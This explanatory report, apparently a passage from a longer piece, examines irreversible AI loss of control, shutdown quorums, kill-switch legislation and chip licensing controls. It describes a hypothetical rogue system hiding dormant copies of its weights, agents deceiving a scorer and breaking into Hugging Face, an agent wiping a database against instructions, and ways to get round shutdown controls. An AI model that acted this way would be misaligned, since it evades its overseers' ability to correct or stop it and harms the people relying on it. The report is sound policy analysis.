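These options are so poor that preparing for a shutdown looks more useful than choosing between them. Gruetzemacher argues for protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity so that a large shutdown would do less harm. Leaders who expected the harm to be manageable would be more willing to order a shutdown while a less drastic one could still work.

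### Copies beyond the operator's reach

A copy of a model's weights can sit on a disk for years and still be usable. To remove the model completely, an operator has to find every copy, because a single remaining one is enough to run the model again.

An operator that doesn't know how many copies of the system exist could estimate the number by having two teams search independently. If one team finds 12 copies, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's copies. That suggests its 10 copies are about half of the total, so there are about 20. Together the teams have found 16 different copies, which leaves about 4 to find.

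But this assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. If someone has hidden a few copies well, both teams will miss them, and the estimate will be too low. Even on its own computers, OpenAI found one more version of its research model after staff had reported shutting down every version.

An AI system that resists removal might store dormant copies of itself. Gruetzemacher describes a system that distributes its weights among ordinary people's devices and leaves behind a program to restart it once emergency measures end. The scenario is hypothetical, and a frontier model would run very slowly on such devices, if at all. Smaller models are a more practical worry. Many modestly capable agents spread across many devices could be hard to eradicate, even if each was easy to defeat.

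Copies can also be out of reach for legitimate reasons. Because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could run the model on its own servers without anyone's permission, and Z.ai could not have switched that copy off. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model whose weights it has published, it can release a corrected version and ask people to delete the old one, but it can't make them do so.

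Gruetzemacher thinks replacing all the affected computers and network equipment could give nearly complete confidence that a rogue system was gone. He doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's existence. The other reliable method is to leave the containment measures in place indefinitely, which would mean living without whatever they had switched off.

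Stopping the first copy of a model from leaving is much easier than regaining control afterwards. Somani and colleagues recommend stronger protection for weights and better sharing of information about who has large amounts of computing power. That information could help responders find a large model that is running, but not one stored on a disk.

A lost copy may become less dangerous over time, because defenders can use newer models against it and fix the flaws it can exploit. But whoever holds its weights can train it further or connect it to better tools.

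## Is irreversible loss of control a separate catastrophic risk?

OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control of their systems in 2026, so they could find out what had gone wrong and try something else. Some researchers treat irreversible loss of control as a different kind of risk, which needs its own preparations. Whether it is also a catastrophic risk depends on what people lose control of. An American law, quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, reserves the term "global catastrophic risk" for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An owner who lost the only password to a film-recommendation chatbot would permanently lose control of it, but would not cause harm on that scale.

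### What makes a permanent loss different

People usually learn to control a technology by failing and trying again. The sceptics' claim that engineering improves after failures depends on this, but a permanent loss removes the second attempt. If the lost system was one of many, its operator can still apply the lesson to the others. This objection to the sceptics therefore applies fully only to things people have just one of, such as a country's electricity grid or humanity's ability to decide its own future.

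Permanently losing control of an AI system can also make other disasters worse. Suppose a system runs a country's electricity grid competently, but nobody can change its instructions. For ten years this causes no harm. Then a drought cuts the output of the hydroelectric dams, and the government wants to ration power to factories so that hospitals have enough. The system keeps supplying whoever pays most, as its operators instructed it to a decade ago. A government that controlled its grid could have managed the drought without much trouble.

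In this example, people lost control ten years before anyone came to harm. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be hard to tell when it happens, especially in advance. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organisation, says in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that the most dangerous case is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. Most dangers cause small harms that warn people before large ones occur, but loss of control may not.

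### How a small annual risk adds up

People can recover from any number of reversible incidents, but a single irreversible one causes a permanent loss. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a serious loss-of-control incident somewhere in the world, and that one in ten such incidents can't be reversed. The chance of an irreversible loss in any one year is then 5% × 0.1 = 0.5%. The chance of at least one in 50 years is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%.

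| Annual chance of a serious incident | Share that nobody can reverse | Chance of at least one serious incident in 50 years | Chance of at least one irreversible loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10 | 92% | 22% |
| 2.5% | 1 in 10 | 72% | 12% |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 92% | 12% |
| 2.5% | 1 in 20 | 72% | 6% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why it might be useful to consider irreversibility separately. Halving the share of incidents that are irreversible reduces the risk of permanent loss as much as halving the number of incidents, though it leaves serious incidents just as common. The two reductions also require different work, since better training and monitoring might prevent incidents, while backups and separate recovery paths make it more likely that people can reverse them.

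Gruetzemacher wants engineers to work on the second number by moving scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly". For example, robots could stop working unless their hardware regularly received a coded authorisation from infrastructure that people control. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that software cannot bypass. The designers of such measures would not have to outsmart a superintelligent system, because even it could not get around the physical and mathematical limits involved. A system might still persuade the people who issue the authorisations, though this is less certain to work than breaking into a computer. Gruetzemacher admits that it is unclear which organisation could compile a full list of the scenarios.

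The calculation assumes that the annual chance of an irreversible loss is constant and doesn't depend on what happened in earlier years. If people learn from reversible incidents, that chance should fall. Suppose it starts at 0.5% and shrinks by a twentieth each year. The 50-year risk is about 9%, and the cumulative risk stays below 10% however many years pass. If the annual chance instead grows by a twentieth each year, because AI systems become more capable or people more dependent on them, the 50-year risk is about 65%. Two people could therefore agree about this year's risk but disagree about whether a permanent loss is likely, if only one of them expects operators to improve faster than the systems do.

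### Where sources draw the line

Researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether permanence should matter to the definition. The table compares three research frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

| Source | How it draws the line | Whether permanence decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control | Partly, because a strict loss must be both permanent and as severe as possible |
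| Gruetzemacher | Regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible" | Yes |
| IST | Warning levels from 0 to 5 | Yes for the step from level 3 to 4, according to one author, but the written criteria don't mention it |
| EU code of practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| California's SB 53 | Loss of control causes death or injury | No |

Stix and colleagues began with 130 publications and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

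Under one classification of loss-of-control events, a "deviation" causes less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from the American government's threshold for a national-level event. One example is a coding agent that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. Eight of the 12 scenarios examined were "bounded" losses, which people could eventually contain at great cost. The other four were "strict" losses, which all ended in human extinction.

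Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore scores the same on both, so the plot can't show whether permanent losses form a separate group. They acknowledge that the two measures can differ, but think they are close enough for these 12 scenarios.

Their categories also have no obvious place for a loss that is permanent but doesn't end in extinction or something equally bad. A bounded loss must be possible to contain, and a strict one must be maximally severe. They leave out human disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain, although it is probably the most important example of a permanent loss that people survive. Gruetzemacher's "impossible" category does include such cases, with outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, all locked in indefinitely.

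The definition in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is one of the few that mention restoring a system. It includes an operator's inability to return the system "to a previous safe state". Ritika Verma, a co-author, says in the interview that the difference between level 3 and level 4 is whether people could, in theory, reverse what is happening. At level 4, that ability may start to break down.

But the report's criteria for level 4 are widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more warning signs in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. OpenAI's agents arguably met several of these in July 2026, when they tried to deceive an automated scorer and broke into Hugging Face, yet both companies recovered. An official who followed the criteria might therefore treat a reversible incident as nearly irreversible. The criteria for level 5, where corrective measures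 no longer work, are much closer to what Verma describes.

The EU code treats loss of control as a separate risk, but not because it might be permanent. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it is one of four kinds of systemic risk that need particular attention, which also include offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Read literally, the code's definition of loss of control would include the agent that wiped the database. Stix and colleagues argue that the drafters can't have meant this, because the code also says that a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

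The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) name loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, however, it counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers and the public report such incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A model that ran out of control for ten minutes and broke someone's arm would qualify, but the electricity grid that nobody could instruct would not qualify until somebody got hurt in the drought. Injury is a practical test because officials can check whether it happened, but it means they hear about a gradual loss of control very late.

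### Whether loss of control is a harm

Safety engineers usually treat loss of control as a cause of harm, not a harm in itself. As Barrett and colleagues describe this view, a system that nobody controls is in a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to damage. On this view, it seems wrong to list loss of control alongside pandemics and wars, because some disasters would be counted twice. Stix and colleagues' 12 loss-of-control scenarios, for example, include two engineered pandemics and a war. Suppose someone puts the risk of an engineered pandemic at 2% and the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 2%, and half of the loss-of-control risk comes from pandemics that an AI system causes. The combined risk is then 3%, not 4%.

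Barrett and colleagues also cite an opposing view, from Gomez (2025), that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm, whatever else happens. This seems too weak a basis for a category of catastrophe, because people who hadn't noticed that they had lost control would feel no distress, and unnoticed loss of control is supposed to be the most dangerous kind.

The case for counting the loss of choice as a harm is stronger. Barrett and colleagues report that writers on existential risk count the lasting disempowerment of humanity as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. On this view, permanently losing the ability to change how AI systems run the world would itself be a catastrophe, even if everyone was well fed. But this only applies to a loss on that scale. If one country loses control of its grid, the harm lies mostly in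 the consequences, such as what happens in the next drought.

The double-counting objection is correct about lists of catastrophes, and anyone adding up risks should take it seriously, but it is not a reason to stop preparing for permanent losses of control as a group. A physical shutdown at a power station is useful whether the AI system that has taken it over would otherwise have caused a blackout, a war or no harm.

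### Control belongs to someone

Another objection is that "loss of control" is too vague to be a category. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. People have control only if they can change their goals, notice and respond to what is happening, cope with likely disturbances, and keep everyone who works for them pursuing roughly the same goals. Control therefore comes in degrees, and it always belongs to someone at some level.

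Their example is the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. The crew permanently lost control of the ship. Yet with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably all have reached New York, "somewhat later, somewhat colder, and somewhat less happy". An irreversible loss at one level need not lead to a loss at the level above, and whether it does may depend on preparations unrelated to the original failure.

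It also matters whose control is lost. If a dictator used AI to make himself impossible to remove, he would have control, but everyone else might lose theirs as permanently as they would in an AI takeover.

Chin and colleagues point out that people constantly lose control, by missing trains or losing elections, and usually without disaster. They therefore reject the idea of loss of control as a single event that one safeguard could prevent. They still distinguish recoverable losses from permanent ones, and conclude that the most important question is whether the people or institution affected can absorb a failure and rebuild, or whether the failure grows until it destroys them. This suggests assessing irreversibility separately at each level, from a single server up to humanity.

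### Knowing that a loss is permanent

Even a precise definition of irreversible loss would be hard to apply during an emergency, because responders would have to rule out every possible remedy, including those they haven't thought of. PocketOS believed an AI agent had permanently destroyed its data until its cloud provider recovered the data.

Losing an encryption key is about as clear a case of irreversible loss as there is. A typical key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 5 trillion years, on average, to find the right one. But the loss is irreversible only if no copy of the key exists, and nobody can prove that with mathematics, because a former engineer, for example, may have kept one.

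EU rules nevertheless give companies little time to make this judgement. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer has two days to report that its model has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. After the Daejeon fire, South Korean officials needed nearly two weeks just to count the systems that had stopped.

Responders could do serious harm by misjudging whether a loss of control is permanent. If they wrongly thought it was, they might abandon a recovery that would have worked, or cut off a region's electricity when a slower measure would have been enough. If they wrongly thought they could reverse it, they might wait while the system spread. During an incident, estimating how much damage will occur before the earliest likely recovery is probably more useful than deciding whether the loss is permanent, because what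 responders should do on the first day is much the same whether recovery would take 30 years or is impossible.

This objection is much weaker before an incident. An engineer can check today whether a design would let people regain control, for instance by counting the copies of a key or rehearsing a cold restart. The category is therefore more useful for deciding what to build than for classifying an emergency.

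### A permanent lockout at one company

Suppose a leading AI company loses the only keys to its weights, all its models stop, and nobody can ever restart them. This irreversible loss would probably cost more than $1.4 billion and might put the company out of business. But its staff would still know how to train a model, and its customers could go elsewhere. The loss would not be a catastrophic risk as American law defines the term.

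Customers might not all be able to switch to another provider at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. Suppose three companies each serve 100 million requests an hour, and each has room for 20 million more. If one stops for good, the other two can take on only 40 million of its requests. The remaining 60 million, a fifth of the total, go unanswered until someone installs more servers or the owner of the locked company's chips lets a competitor use them. The shortage might last months and do a lot of damage, especially if hospitals were among the customers left out, but it would end.

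A stopped system could cause a catastrophe if people needed it to build its replacement. For example, the electricity grids and chip factories of many countries might all rely on this company's model, with no other model able to do the work. Competitors would need power and chips to build a substitute, but the grids and factories couldn't supply them without that substitute. This is the loop between login, cluster and key store on a much larger scale. People could break it by running some grids and factories by hand, if enough people still knew how and food and medicine lasted until the substitute was ready.

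If the models kept running instead, the company's staff couldn't stop them, but the data centre's owner or the police could still cut the power. The lockout would become catastrophic only if the models could do harm on a very large scale and these outsiders couldn't stop them either. That is what people fear from an AI takeover or a coup, and the company's loss of its keys would be a small part of such a catastrophe.

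Bank regulators face a similar problem with banks whose collapse would bring down others. They sort the most important banks into five tiers, require larger financial reserves in each higher tier, and keep the top tier empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI companies should also face obligations that increase with the number of people who depend on them. An AI company's reserves would do little for a hospital whose model had stopped, so it might be more useful to require the company to show, in a rehearsal, that its most important customers could switch to something else within a few days.

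## Who should be able to order a shutdown or a restart?

An operator can make an AI system easier to stop by letting more people stop it, but any of them might misuse that power or lose a key to someone who would. If the operator instead requires several people to agree, one dishonest employee can't halt the system alone, but he may be able to block a shutdown that everyone else wants. Governments that want the power to halt dangerous models face the same problem, and must also decide who can let a model start again.

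### Five key holders

Suppose a company gives shutdown keys to five people and sets a quorum, the number of key holders who must agree to shut the system down. Each holder has a 0.9 probability of being reachable in an emergency and a 0.02 probability of being corrupt. For simplicity, assume these events are independent.

With a quorum of three, the company can act if it reaches at least three holders. The chance of this is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or about 99.1%. Misuse requires at least three corrupt holders. The chance of that is about 0.008%, by the same calculation with 0.02 in place of 0.9 and 0.98 in place of 0.1.

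| Quorum | Chance that the company can reach enough holders | Chance that corrupt holders could act without anyone else | Refusals needed to block a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.6% | 5 |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.4% | 4 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% | 3 |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.00008% | 2 |
| 5 | 59.0% | Almost none | 1 |

A quorum of three looks best on these figures. There is a 9.6% chance that at least one of the five people is corrupt. That person could stop a healthy system if one person's order is enough, or keep a dangerous one running if all five must agree.

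The figures also depend on how long the company can wait. If it has only five minutes, it might have a 60% chance of reaching each holder. A quorum of three could then act 68% of the time, compared with 99% for a quorum of one.

The least realistic assumption is that outages and key thefts affect each holder independently. If all five holders log in through one service that is down 1% of the time, a quorum of any size will be unable to act at least 1% of the time. If there is a 1% chance that an intruder copies all five keys from the same server, the risk of misuse with a quorum of three rises from 0.008% to about 1%. Keeping the keys in different places would therefore reduce the risk of misuse much more than raising the quorum from three to four.

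Requiring a quorum to approve a shutdown or restart doesn't help if every member believes the same false report. If they all rely on one monitoring system, whoever controls that system can persuade honest people to stop a healthy model or leave a dangerous one running.

### Making a system easier to stop than to restart

Stopping an AI system by mistake usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous one running, so one sensible arrangement is to let any of the five holders stop the system but require three to restart it. If one holder stops it for a bad reason, the company has about a 95% chance of reaching three of the other four straight away.

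The corrupt holder can then stop the system again after each restart. The company could suspend a holder's key after he uses it, until his colleagues have reviewed what he did. But an outsider who knew how to cause false alarms could then get honest holders to use up their keys one by one, and attack after the fifth alarm.

The restart quorum can also be too high. If all five had to agree, one person could stop the system and block the restart until the company paid him, locking the operator out without changing a password or damaging anything.

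Some attackers would need to stop a system only briefly. If a company's models watch its network for intruders, halting them for an hour may give a thief enough time. It is harder to justify letting one person stop a system like this, or one that a hospital relies on, unless a backup takes over the work.

Another option is a stop that expires. One holder could halt the system for four hours, after which it would restart unless three holders had confirmed the stop. This limits what one dishonest person can do, but there is a 0.9% chance that the company can't reach three holders in time, and a dangerous system would then restart by itself. An operator that is more worried about its agents than about its staff should probably choose a stop that lasts until people lift it.

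A quorum does little to protect the company from the chief executive if she appoints all five holders. She would have less influence over a board member or a regulator, but they would know less about the system and might be slower to respond.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could get a model switched off without a law written for the purpose. The Department of Commerce issued export controls covering Anthropic's new models, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, argues that the models were so good at hacking that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against them.

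Customers, including Americans, lost both models at once, although export controls are normally aimed at foreign recipients. One likely reason is that an AI company can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign, so it can be sure of complying only by cutting everyone off. A business that relied on either model would have had to switch to a different one or wait.

The suspension lasted less than eight weeks. By 23 July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) was reporting that the controls had "temporarily blocked access".

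Anthropic still had the weights, the servers and the keys, so it could have restarted the models, but it was not permitted to. To a customer, this would have looked much like a lockout. A clean backup or a separate recovery path doesn't help when the obstacle is legal. The company needed the government to reverse its decision or a court to overrule it.

The case also shows how much an order depends on the company's willingness to obey. Anthropic switched the models off itself. An order would have been less effective if a company had ignored it, and it would have had no effect on a copy of the weights on someone else's servers.

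### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want to replace this improvised power with a dedicated one. Their bill, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

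None of the four is an ability to restart or restore. The bill mentions moving work that depends on a model to "a backup system or an earlier version", but only in a list of measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Unless the Secretary required a fallback, a company could therefore comply with the bill without having one for a hospital that uses its model.

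The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
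- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

The first kind doesn't specify who interferes, so it appears to include an employee who blocks a shutdown as well as a model that does. The fourth is much wider than Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, because it doesn't require control to be hard to regain.

After a shutdown order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of what the model did, so that the model could be restarted later and investigators could study the fault. But an insider could copy a dangerous model while its weights are stored. If somebody deliberately corrupted the model, the weights may be the best evidence of how they did it, so keeping them under heavy guard seems better than deleting them.

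The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the decision. In terms of the earlier calculation, the federal government would have a quorum of one for stopping a model. That makes sense in an emergency, as long as there is a good way to correct a mistake.

### Incidents that the bill might miss

Lieu claims in his press release that the bill addresses the problems raised by Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and by OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but its text may not cover either case. The concern about Anthropic's models was their ability to hack, and a dangerous ability is not one of the four kinds of incident. Lieu said in October that people must be able to turn a model off "if it's got capabilities you did not expect", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.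 His bill would require companies to have that power, but the Secretary could not order them to use it until something had gone wrong.

Another difficulty is that the bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that covered incidents must happen outside structured testing, whereas the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could reply that the agents left the test when they reached the internet. The bill's definition of red-teaming, or adversarial testing, supports this reply because it requires a controlled environment. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

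New models may also fall outside the law because it covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If those words refer to a particular model, a model released in June would have earned nothing the year before and would not be covered until at least the following January. If they refer to all of a company's large models, there would be no such delay. The bill lets the Secretary revise the definitions every year, so she or he could settle the question by rule.

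The fines would also deter a large company less than a small one. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would quickly ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, but it would be only about 15% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The larger company might decide to disobey and pay the fine, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

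The bill also does not require companies to show in advance that their switch works. The government would check by audit or inspection after an order. Under another clause, a company is not penalized for a technical defect if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed when it was needed might avoid a fine by repairing it within that period.

### How an order ends

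A company that thinks an order is wrong would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't specify whether the court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

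Keeping an order in force during an appeal is reasonable, since a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in five days. The larger gap is that the bill has no clause on how an order ends. It sets no expiry date, no test a company must pass before restarting the model, and no duty on the Secretary to review the order.

Suppose a company receives an order on 1 March, accepts that the order was right, and finishes fixing the fault on 10 May, 70 days later. Both deadlines for a challenge have passed, and neither procedure was designed for a company that agrees with the order. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the bill gives the company no formal way to ask and sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide. A company could then remain in the position Anthropic was in during June for much longer.

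On 16 November, California published a report recommending that officials be able to order an immediate halt to dangerous AI models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's proposal |
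|---|---|---|
| Who could give the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
| What would justify it | A covered incident that has already occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Whether a challenge suspends it | Not while the Secretary reconsiders; no rule for the court | It takes effect at once, but a court could suspend it |
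| How it ends | No clause | Officials withdraw it when the immediate danger has passed |
| What follows | Audit of compliance and a report to Congress | Investigation and new safety guidance |

The condition "when the danger has passed" is still open to dispute. Stopping a model removes the immediate danger, so a company could claim the same day that the condition was met, while an official afraid of blame could deny it for years. A better rule might require the company to show that it had found and removed the cause, and then let it reconnect the model gradually, as in an ordinary recovery. The rule might also require a second official to approve the restart, which would make the lower quorum for stopping and the higher one for restarting a legal requirement.

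CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the Californian proposal would require developers to demonstrate beforehand that they can shut their models down, which is another advantage. Whoever checks the demonstration would need some independence. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report therefore suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

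### Where the proposals stand

By late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. House Democrats have elected him to lead their caucus, which gives him more influence over the agenda of the next Congress, where his party will have control. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts a difficult fight, partly because President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

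John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

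Paul's objection is a good argument against a vague requirement, but the Kill Switch Act largely avoids it by covering only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Kennedy's approach protects companies from a government that might misuse the switch, but does nothing about a company that recognises a danger and decides that stopping would cost too much.

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it would allow the government to act before an incident. That would give officials a better chance of preventing a disaster, but it would also make it easier for them to stop a company for political reasons, because it is hard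 to prove that a disaster wasn't about to happen.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that told officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutdown. It didn't require any company to install one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required certain developers to be able to shut their models down fully and promptly. After the experts reported, his administration drafted legislation, and in late November he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, also supports a state shutdown power, which California won't have until lawmakers act.

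Britain has considered giving orders to data centres as well as to the companies that build models. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under security regulation and let a minister direct regulated organisations to act against a threat to national security, for instance by isolating a high-risk system. A minister could use this power against a model on British servers even if its developer was abroad or refused to help. Like cutting a building's power, such an order might also stop other customers' work.

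### Shutdown controls in chips

All of these laws rely on a company or a data centre to carry out the order. Some researchers would rather put the control in the chips, so that a model stops even if the people running it refuse to cooperate. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, James Petrie (2024) describes a system in which AI chips work only while they have an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The regulator can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie thinks manufacturers could add this system to some existing chips by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip.

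This might help with the hardest case in recovery, a copy of the weights on somebody else's servers. The regulator wouldn't have to find the copy or know who was running it, as long as it could identify the chips whose owners had not accounted for them. The copy would stop when those chips' licences ran out. But it would keep running on older chips without the control, and a smaller model may not need specialised chips at all.

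With 30-day licences, a chip would keep running for an average of about 15 days after the regulator decided to stop it, which is far too long in an emergency. One-hour licences would stop it within an hour, but every chip would also stop if the licensing service was down for more than an hour.

Licences also reverse the effect of a quorum, because people must now agree to keep the chips running. Suppose three of five officials must sign each weekly renewal, and each is available with probability 0.9, as before. Each renewal has a 0.9% chance of failing merely because too few officials are available. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown is 1 − 0.9914⁵², or about 36%. The officials would need several days to collect the signatures, so each week's licence would have to overlap with the next.

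Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), its chief security officer, David Reber, argues that such a switch is a permanent flaw that the chip's owner can't control and that hackers would try to exploit. He also rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to turn that feature on.

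Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may not want chips that the American government could disable. But security researchers have raised similar concerns about government access to hardware since the 1990s. Reber cites the Clipper chip of 1993, which encrypted phone calls but let the American government obtain the keys. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. A shutdown control could likewise stop honest owners but not the people it was meant to stop.

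Petrie concedes that someone with physical access to a chip could get around a firmware-only control, though he thinks this would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. A rogue AI might therefore escape the control if it ran on a few chips, but it would have more trouble if it needed a whole data centre.

The regulator's signing key would be a more tempting target than any single chip. A thief who copied it could license stolen chips indefinitely. If the regulator lost its only copy, every chip would stop when its licence ran out. A new key would help only if the designers had built the chips to accept one safely.
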